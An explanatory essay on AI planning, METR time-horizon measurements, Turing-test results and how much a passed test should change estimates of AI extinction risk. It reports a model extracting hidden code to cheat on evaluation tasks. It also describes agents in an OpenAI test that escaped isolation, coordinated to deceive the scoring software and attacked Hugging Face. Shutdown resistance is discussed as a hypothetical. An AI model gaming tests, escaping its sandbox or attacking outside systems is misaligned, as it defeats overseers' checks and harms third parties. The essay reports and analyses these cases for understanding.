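Reasoning models do much of their planning in writing, but a model can also plan without writing anything down. In the simplest case, it plans one word ahead. To answer "What do you call someone who studies the stars?" with "An astronomer", it has to choose "An" over "A" based on the word it will write next. A researcher who studied Claude's internal workings gives this example in the discussion of *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*.

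The best-known evidence comes from rhyming poems. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku a line about a man who saw a carrot and had to grab it. The model's next line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The team found internal activity representing "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. They had expected it to improvise and look for a rhyme only when it reached the last word.

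They then changed that activity. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line that led up to "habit". In 25 randomly chosen poems, they inserted either "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended its line with the inserted word in 70 per cent of cases. One poem began with the moon's gentle light, which the model had originally rhymed with "night". After the change it wrote, "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit." Another line, about rain, ended with a timid hare, so the team may have inserted something closer to the idea of the animal than to the word.

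This is stronger evidence than Arghal and colleagues had for the maze-solving model, whose upcoming steps they could partly read but hardly change. In Claude, the planned word affected the whole line. Making the same kind of change at other points in the carrot poem had no effect, which also fits a plan made at the line break.

The plan covers fewer than ten words, though, and Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their tools may have missed planning in the others, or the model may not always plan. They say their method gives a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the cases they published are ones where it worked.

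Someone reading the poem couldn't tell that the model had planned the rhyme, because a rhyme found at the last moment looks just like one chosen in advance. Asking the model wouldn't help much either. When the team asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school. But inside the network, one process had roughly estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit, and the model had combined the two results.

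### How long a task an AI can finish

Puzzles end when the solver hands in a plan, but in most real work something then goes wrong and the plan has to change. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tests how models handle this by giving them tools and tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and computer security. It reports the results as a time horizon, a measure that Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*.

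METR pays skilled people to do the tasks and records how long they take. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve to its successes and failures:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^*b*)

Here *t* is the time a person needs to complete the task, *b* is how steeply the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the time horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half. If *b* is 1, a model with a two-hour horizon should complete 80 per cent of half-hour tasks and 20 per cent of eight-hour tasks.

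According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, meaning it had about an even chance of completing tasks that take people that long. Models usually finish several times faster than people do, so the horizon isn't how long GPT-5 worked. Its chance of success also varied between tasks of similar length. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third and always failed about a third.

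A thousand one-hour maths problems are a thousand short tasks rather than one thousand-hour task, because a different person could do each one. METR describes a typical long task as fixing a complicated program in which each repair reveals a new problem. By this standard, even a long Turing test is usually a series of short tasks. A player can answer a question about their job and then one about the weather almost independently, as long as they don't contradict themselves.

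Horizons have grown very fast. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. In January, Cotra had guessed that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, but by March she thought this was much too low. METR published an update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). By then, models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week (Faisal, 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*), and the horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

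The figures are much less certain than the trend. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 ranged from 5.3 to 66 hours, largely because there were few long tasks to test the model on. METR (2026) had expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228 that January, but only 31 of them took people eight hours or more. ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent, but a consistent error in the human times could put every horizon off by more than a factor of two in either direction.

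The time-horizon scale is also uneven. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that tasks that take people half an hour are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Early progress on the chart may look more impressive than it was, but this doesn't explain the growth from hours to days.

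Cheating also distorts the results. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested in the same way. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The model's horizon depends heavily on whether such runs count as successes. A model that cheats hasn't shown that it can do the task, but it may have planned fairly well to avoid doing it.

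### Paid work and tasks that need judgement

The Remote Labor Index measures something closer to ordinary employment. It tests AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid for, and counts how often the result is at least as good as the professional's. In *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025), the best agent managed 2.5 per cent. Thirteen months later, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Fable 5.2 and about 21 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. The index isn't a pure test of planning, since an agent can fail a project for other reasons, such as poor taste in design, but an agent that couldn't carry a job through many steps would hardly ever succeed.

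Models do worst where nobody can check the answer automatically. In one task from METR's November update, models designed new tests for AI. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

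Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that time horizons badly exaggerate what AI can do at work. He compared projections based on METR's chart with data OpenAI and Google have published about tasks inside their own companies. At an 80 per cent success rate, the projected horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure for the same models and 41 times longer than Google's. His numbers imply horizons of only about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

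Naam is probably right that work is messier than METR's tasks, and METR warns that its tasks are unusually tidy. But he converted scores on a different index into time horizons, so part of the gap could come from the conversion. Employees may also hand over tasks that depend on things only they know, or that nobody could complete. His figures are a good reason not to assume that a model with a one-week horizon could replace someone for a week. They don't show that the model can't plan, since finishing METR's long tasks seems to require planning.

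### The same models on both kinds of test

Few models have taken both a Turing test and a planning test. The table combines Jones and Bergen's results with those from the planning studies.

| Model | Judges took it for human | Planning puzzles solved | Disguised puzzles solved | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 50% (two-party, 5 min) | 0 of 360 hard ones | 0 of 360 | – |
| GPT-4 | 54% (two-party, 5 min) | 206 of 600 easy ones | 17 of 600 | – |
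| GPT-5 | 59% (three-party, 15 min) | 205 of 360 hard ones | 152 of 360 | about 2 h 17 min |

GPT-3.5 passed for human half the time in the Turing test but solved none of the puzzles that Corrêa and colleagues set. GPT-5 solved more than half of them, yet its Turing test result was only nine points higher. Someone who saw only the judges' verdicts couldn't have known how much better GPT-5 was at the puzzles.

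The win rates aren't directly comparable, because the formats differ and GPT-5's judges had three times as long. All three models also had a persona prompt in the Turing tests but no similar help with strategy in the puzzles, and GPT-4's puzzles were far easier than the other two models'. Developers update models under the same name, so the versions may differ between studies. A reasoning model can also use much more computation on a difficult plan than on a line of small talk. Three models are too few to establish how closely the two abilities are related in general, but the table does show that a model can win a short Turing test about as often as chance would predict while scoring zero on a hard planning test.

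Today's leading systems, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, can hold conversations and also complete long tasks in which the plan has to change along the way. But passing for human in conversation doesn't show that a model can plan. A pass would look much the same whether the model could plan for a week or not at all, so testing its planning requires a task that depends on it.

### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

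In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents to test how well they could exploit weaknesses in software. The agents were supposed to be cut off from each other. A mistake in the test made some of their tasks impossible. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, and over several days they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found when they spent six days at OpenAI examining the records.

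The agents were trying to pass tasks they couldn't solve. They divided the work of deceiving the scoring software into several projects, and one agent gave out hundreds of assignments, which others split up further. Some agents ran experiments that could have ruined their own scores, because the results would help the group. The attack grew out of one of these projects. METR concluded that the attack's main purpose was to find out how the scoring worked, and that stealing the answers mattered less. Some agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack went beyond their task, but joined in anyway.

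This is goal-directed planning by the definitions used so far, because the agents looked for another route when the direct one failed and took steps that would help only much later. It also resembles the reward-seeking that Højmark and colleagues measured in o3, although a later investigation can't separate a desire for the score from other motives as cleanly as their experiment did.

The agents also planned around a check that, as far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built. They had worked out early on how to produce the codes that would prove success, but they believed the scoring software would read their records and disqualify anyone who had obtained a code improperly. Their search was persistent and well organised, even though it was based on this mistaken prediction.

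The investigators warn that the records are missing some of the agents' communication. There was so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI tools, which were often unreliable. OpenAI could remove confidential details from the report, though METR says nothing important to its conclusions is missing. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model mainly responsible was an internal prototype that the company never meant to release, so the incident doesn't show how public chatbots typically behave.

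Turing tests don't measure behaviour like this, because a model making small talk with a judge has no scoring software to tamper with and no other agents to recruit. Even the agents' most human-sounding messages were poor evidence of what they were doing. One agent wrote, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board", but a novelist could have written that line for any excited character. The investigators learned far more by tracing which agents took on which assignments and what they did next.

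Skill with language still helped the agents, who used it to ask for help, share discoveries, assign work and warn newcomers about mistakes. AlphaZero can plan very well in chess, but it can't ask another program for help. For these agents, writing clear messages was part of carrying out the plan, and the messages worked without anyone mistaking the agents for human.

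## How far a Turing-test headline should move an estimate of extinction risk

Someone who puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at 6 per cent and then reads that a chatbot has passed a Turing test should usually end up between 6 and 7 per cent. These figures are illustrative, but the change would be small from most other starting points too. The main exception is people who learned from chatbots, around 2023, that AI was improving much faster than they had thought.

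### What people took the results to show

Soon after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, more than 1,000 researchers and technologists (Fortune, 2023) signed an open letter calling for a slowdown in developing systems more powerful than GPT-4. Yoshua Bengio, who signed it, wrote in *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test* that we had passed "a critical threshold" because machines could now converse with us and pretend to be human. The danger he saw in this was that people would use them for political manipulation. He added that the letter didn't claim GPT-4 would become autonomous and threaten humanity, "which would be technically wrong".

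In July 2023, Yoshua Bengio told a US Senate subcommittee that science had reached the milestone Turing proposed, but that this didn't mean human-level AI had arrived (*Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, 2023). Jones and Bergen hadn't published any results yet, so he was relying on his impression that ChatGPT "can feel human to many of us".

When researchers reported in 2025 that GPT-4.5 had passed the Turing test, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called it "a test of human gullibility, not a test of intelligence" in *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test*. He had made the same complaint in 2014 about Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that posed as a Ukrainian boy. He wrote that its success was "not the advent of SkyNet", the computer network that tries to destroy humanity in the *Terminator* films. The Skeptic's *The Turing test is no longer fit for purpose* (2026) similarly mocks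 people who treat the test as a "magical talisman" that will reveal when a language model is about to become Skynet.

Marcus overstated the results when he wrote that ChatGPT loses to ELIZA without the persona prompt. Without it, GPT-4o won 21 per cent of its games, slightly below ELIZA's 23 per cent, but GPT-4.5 won 36 per cent. Melanie Mitchell, who studies complexity at the Santa Fe Institute, had gone further than Marcus in 2024, when she told Communications of the ACM that language models had not passed the test at all and that people took Turing's idea too literally.

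News reports mostly warned about deception. According to Live Science's *GPT-4.5 is the first AI model to pass an authentic Turing test* (2025), passing doesn't indicate true humanlike intelligence, but the same skill could help people build systems that exploit others by imitating emotions. Rao found the result troubling for a similar reason. In UC San Diego's account, Bergen worried about bots that talk people into sharing their social security numbers. Neither Live Science nor the university mentions extinction.

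In early 2026 four academics at UC San Diego argued in *Nature* that language models already have general intelligence. Johnson explains in an article for the University of California that they sort the evidence into three levels. The lowest is adequate conversation, which they call the Turing-test level. The next is expert performance, such as winning olympiad gold medals, and the highest is revolutionary scientific discoveries. So even people who think artificial general intelligence has arrived treat a passed Turing test as the weakest evidence for it.

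None of these writers argued directly from a passed test to extinction. Marcus and The Skeptic criticized an inference their readers might make, while Bengio used the milestone as a sign of how fast AI was improving.

### How much a pass reveals about one model

How strongly a pass supports a claim depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the pass is if the claim is true than if it is false. One such claim is that a particular model pursues goals over long tasks, meaning it keeps working towards an outcome for hours or days and looks for another way when one fails.

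In a hypothetical group of 100 language models, 20 pursue goals over long tasks. Half of those 20 would pass a Turing test, and so would 40 per cent of the other 80. Nobody has measured these figures, and they serve only as an illustration. In total, 42 models pass, 10 that pursue such goals and 32 that don't. A model that passes therefore has a 10 in 42 chance of pursuing them, or about 24 per cent, up from 20. Of the 58 models that fail, 10 pursue such goals, so a fail lowers the chance to about 17 per cent. The likelihood ratio of a pass is 0.5 ÷ 0.4, or 1.25.

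Suppose the same 100 models are given a job that takes several days, with the most obvious way of doing it blocked. If half of the 20 models that pursue goals over long tasks finish the job, but only 5 per cent of the other 80 do, then 10 of the 14 that finish pursue such goals. The likelihood ratio is 10, and the chance that a model pursues goals over long tasks rises from 20 per cent to about 71 per cent if it finishes the job.

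There are good reasons to put the ratio for a Turing test close to 1, the value at which a pass would tell us nothing. Programs have done well or badly on the test for reasons other than their ability to pursue goals over long tasks. GPT-4.5's win rate doubled when Jones and Bergen added a character and a style guide to its prompt, which didn't change what the network could do over a long task. Marcus, in *Just now, from Sam Altman himself*, cites an experiment in which ELIZA beat GPT-3.5, but in Jones and Bergen's 2024 study GPT-3.5 fooled more than twice as many judges as ELIZA did. Goostman's promoters announced that it had passed, though it mostly gave canned answers and changed the subject.

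The ratio could even be below 1. Training a model to spend days repairing software might make it worse at small talk. If 40 per cent of the models that pursue long-term goals passed and 50 per cent of the others did, a pass would lower the chance that a model pursues such goals from 20 per cent to about 17 per cent.

Inferring goals from talk seems natural because it works so well for people. A stranger on a train who chats easily about her weekend can almost certainly plan a holiday, since few adults can do one without the other. The philosopher Tim Maudlin makes a related point about intelligence in a comment on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* (2026). In a grocery store, you can tell at a glance that something is a fruit. But if you knew that many people had spent a long time making things that only look like fruit, and that you might be holding one, you would learn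 much less from that glance. Humanlike text from a language model deserves the same caution, because the model's developers trained it on human writing.

How far a pass should move the estimate also depends on what the reader already knew. A pass is quite informative to someone who knows only that the machine runs some computer program, because almost every program ever written would fail. Those that pass are mostly recent language models, which developers also use to build agents. But a headline about GPT-4.5 names the model, and anyone who knows that it is a language model has already taken that connection to agents into account.

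Several headlines can also look like more evidence than they are. Ten independent passes, each with a ratio of 1.25, would have a combined ratio of about 9.3 and raise the chance from 20 per cent to about 70 per cent. But ten articles about the same experiment count as only one pass. For example, Live Science in 2025 and Rao in June 2026 both wrote about the same 1,023 games.

### From one model to the risk of extinction

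The table gives an example probability for each of the four claims in the argument for extinction risk, assuming the claims before it are true. The probabilities cover the period ending in 2050.

| Claim | Illustrative probability | What a passed Turing test changes |
|---|---|---|
| Developers build AI that is better than people at most of what it takes to get things done | 0.5 | May raise it slightly |
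| That AI pursues goals | 0.6 | Almost nothing |
| Its goals differ from ours in a way that matters | 0.4 | Almost nothing |
| People cannot stop it | 0.5 | May raise it slightly, if passing shows a talent for deception |

Multiplying the four probabilities (0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.5) gives a risk of 6 per cent. A pass is mainly evidence about when very capable AI will arrive. If it raises the probability of arrival by 2050 from 0.5 to 0.55, the risk rises to 6.6 per cent. Even if it made arrival by 2050 certain, the risk would only double to 12 per cent, because the other three probabilities would stay the same.

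In his testimony, Bengio listed four factors that governments can influence: who has access to powerful AI, whether it acts as its makers intend, its "raw intellectual power", and how much it can affect the world. A Turing test is weak evidence about a model's intellectual power and has no bearing on whether a developer will give it the means to affect the world, such as a bank account.

A pass could be some evidence about whether people could stop a dangerous AI, because a machine that can lie convincingly might hide its plans from its operators. Jones calls the test "a game about lying for the models" and thinks they seem very good at it. But GPT-4.5 lied because researchers told it to, in a style they had chosen, and it had to keep this up for only five minutes. Operators can check a system's records for months. If the probability that people couldn't stop such a system rose from 0.5 to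 0.52 because of the pass, the 6.6 per cent would become about 6.9.

A better objection is that the claims aren't independent. If very capable AI arrives sooner, people have less time to learn how to control it. Bengio told the Senate that human-level AI within about five years would be particularly worrying, because scientists, regulators and international organisations would probably need much longer to deal with the threats. So someone who raises the chance of capable AI to 0.55 might also raise the chance that nobody can stop it to 0.55, bringing the risk to about 7.3 per cent. This effect matters most to people who already feel sure that such AI is coming. If they learn that it will come in ten years instead of thirty, their estimate of whether it will come stays the same, but they expect twenty fewer years to prepare.

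These changes are smaller for anyone who has followed AI closely. Suppose a reader has heard nothing about AI for years, and thinks a model was 55 per cent likely to pass by 2025 if very capable AI is coming by 2050, and 45 per cent likely if it isn't. A pass raises his probability that very capable AI is coming by 2050 from 0.5 to 0.55. Another reader also starts at 0.5, but already knows that the model writes working programs and does well in exams. She thinks a pass was 90 per cent likely if very capable AI is coming by 2050 and 88 per cent likely if it isn't, since a model with those abilities could probably hold a casual conversation either way. Her probability rises to about 0.506, and her estimate of the risk to about 6.1 per cent.

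Other results now include some AI agents completing work that would take a programmer a week. A reader who knows this and still changes her estimate of extinction risk much because of a five-minute Turing test is probably counting the same progress twice.

### Whose views chatbots changed

Some people's estimates did change a great deal, and for partly good reasons. Bengio told the Senate that he used to expect human-level AI to take between a few decades and a century, but that by July 2023 he thought it might take between a few years and a couple of decades. Hinton had thought AI would take up to 50 years to outsmart people, but cut this to between 5 and 20, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers*. In the Nobel Prize's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton* (2024), he gave a 50 per cent chance of AI becoming smarter than us within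 4 to 19 years, and regretted that he hadn't worried about it sooner.

A chess program's success is little evidence of whether a machine could draft a contract. Chatbots were more surprising because a single network, trained mostly in one way, could do a bit of almost everything that people do with words. *Jagged Intelligence*, in The Yale Review, quotes the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski, who wrote that it was as if "a space alien suddenly appeared" and could talk to us. Bengio testified that the method behind the models wasn't revolutionary, but he and many others hadn't expected them to improve so much with more data and computing power. This improvement suggested that developers might get much further by adding still more of both, without waiting for a breakthrough.

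The likelihood ratio could be large for someone who had thought this unlikely. A researcher in 2015 might have given very capable AI a 30 per cent chance of arriving by 2050. She might also have put the chance of a fluent, general chatbot by 2023 at 50 per cent if such AI was on the way and 10 per cent if it wasn't. When ChatGPT appeared, she should have raised her 30 per cent to about 68 per cent (0.15 ÷ 0.22). With the other three probabilities from the table, her estimate of extinction risk would have risen from 3.6 per cent to about 8.2 per cent. These figures are illustrative, like the others, but they show that language ability could reasonably more than double somebody's estimate without revealing anything about a chatbot's motives.

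A decent objection to this is that people may have been so impressed because fluent speech is a sign of broad intelligence in humans, but GPT-4 could chat very well while failing nearly all of Kambhampati's disguised block puzzles. If language is easier for a machine than it looks, because there is so much text to learn from, the researcher should have thought a fluent chatbot more likely in either case and changed her mind less. I think this was a serious reason for caution in 2023. Language models have since become good at planning too, which suggests that the people who shortened their timelines were moving in the right direction.

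But ChatGPT came out in late 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. When Jones and Bergen reported two years later that GPT-4.5 had passed the Turing test, anyone who had talked to a chatbot already had most of this evidence.

The Turing test did not persuade Hinton either, even though he thought AI had passed it. Information Age's *Geoffrey Hinton realised mankind was history when AI got the joke* mentions a Google model, PaLM, that could explain why a joke was funny. The headline ties his realisation to the joke, but in the article his remark that "we were history" follows a point about how neural networks share what they have learned.

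Hinton explained that point at a conference in May 2024, in Digital Watch's *Keynote interview with Geoffrey Hinton (remote) and Nicholas Thompson (in-person)* (2024). Developers can run many identical copies of a digital model, each on a different part of the data. Each copy works out how its connections should change, and the copies combine these changes, so each one learns from all the data. People have to pass on what they know in sentences, which is far slower. Hinton had spent fifty years assuming that making computers more like the brain would improve them. In early 2023 he concluded that digital computers had an advantage the brain could never have, and that AI would therefore overtake us sooner than he had thought. A judge in a Turing test could not have discovered that advantage by chatting with a model.

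According to Bengio's testimony, Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, also came to think that human-level AI might be only years or a couple of decades away, but he didn't come to share their fears. In AI Business' *A Giant in AI Leaves Google, Fearing a Coming Dystopia*, he rejects the idea that machines will dominate people simply because they are smarter. So someone can expect capable AI fairly soon without thinking that it will be dangerous. LeCun may have changed his mind about the timing less than Bengio implied, since Hinton said in 2024 that LeCun still thought a cat was more intelligent than the current systems.

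Chatbots did much less to change the views of people who had expected very capable AI all along. Soares and Yudkowsky, who were already worried, say that recent progress informs their views, but they regard chatbots as "a pit stop along the way" to the superintelligence that companies are trying to build. They credit ChatGPT with making the public willing to discuss the subject, and think this is partly why people read their book. More public attention doesn't necessarily mean that the danger has grown.

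The security expert Bruce Schneier suspected another reason for the alarm. In *AI Risks* (2023), an essay written with Nathan Sanders, he argued that Hinton and Bengio seemed "deeply invested" in the idea that there was no limit to what their creations could do. He also worried that talk of a distant catastrophe would distract from present harms, such as racist policing. A reader called Medo replied that many people no longer thought the danger was distant, and that rapid progress had made the question urgent for him, whatever one thought about the far future. This answers the charge that the worry is only about the far future. Schneier might still be right about Hinton's and Bengio's pride in their work, but that wouldn't show whether their new timelines are correct.

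### Two mistakes about motives

People on both sides can go wrong by drawing conclusions about an AI's goals from its conversation. Worried people may hear humanlike talk and infer humanlike motives. They might then raise their probability that capable AI pursues goals from 0.6 to 0.9, which would increase their estimate of extinction risk from 6 to 9 per cent on almost no evidence. Even humanlike motives wouldn't clearly be a reason for more fear. A machine that had them might share our affection for children and our dislike of killing, so its goals would be less likely to differ from ours.

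Hinton sometimes comes close to this. In his Nobel interview he said that intelligent machines will "be like us", and that more intelligent things are rarely controlled by less intelligent ones. The only good exception he could think of was a baby controlling its mother. LeCun replied that even among humans, the smartest people are not the ones who dominate. Both arguments draw on creatures whose motives come from evolution, so neither is a good guide to what a machine will do. Hinton doesn't think a takeover is inevitable, and called anyone who does "crazy". He has also said that we have to stop machines from wanting control, which would make no sense if that desire came automatically with intelligence.

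The AI Bengio described to the Senate, like Bostrom's pi machine, resists being turned off only because that would stop it from achieving its goal. His argument doesn't rely on a comparison with people, so LeCun's point about the smartest people doesn't answer it.

Sceptics make the opposite mistake when they notice that a chatbot has no motives of its own and conclude that no AI will have any. They may well be right about the chatbot. The *Nature* article, which is hardly hostile to AI, grants that current language models "do not form independent goals or initiate action unprompted", and compares them to the Oracle of Delphi, who answered only when asked. But the sceptics' conclusion sets the probability that capable AI pursues goals to zero, which makes the product of the four probabilities zero however likely the other three claims are. The behaviour of one kind of AI is too little evidence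 for so large a change.

In 2023 Bengio could already point to AutoGPT, an experimental program, as proof that it was fairly easy to turn a question-answering chatbot into a system that acts on the internet. A commenter on the *Nature* article, signing as "Not so fast", pointed out that chatbots which complained of being enslaved did not stop listening to the user and try to break into their own servers. This was a good reason to doubt the complaints but a poor guide to other systems, because within months OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face while trying to pass a test.

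Saying that such systems only behave as if they had goals offers little reassurance, because a system that only behaves as if it wants to stay switched on is just as hard to switch off as one that really wants to. An essay in Tech Policy Press recommends this way of speaking about knowledge, so that a language model that passes the bar exam is said to behave as if it knows the law. That is sensible advice for anyone considering using the model for legal work, but it doesn't help much in judging the danger from a system's apparent goals.

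Marcus avoids the sceptics' mistake by limiting his claim to what AI systems could do at the time. He wrote in 2025 that they still lacked much of what they needed for reasoning, planning and common sense. He also has a harder test, which he calls the comprehension challenge. A machine would have to follow something like four seasons of the television drama *Succession* and explain who is lying to whom, and why. He was willing to bet that no system then available would come close to human performance. Passing would be much better evidence of intelligence than five minutes of small talk, but a machine could work out what the characters want without wanting anything itself.

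We can learn about a machine's goals only by observing what it does when it can act. In an April 2025 interview quoted by PPC Land, Hinton called AI agents "more dangerous" than systems that only answer questions, because agents can also act.
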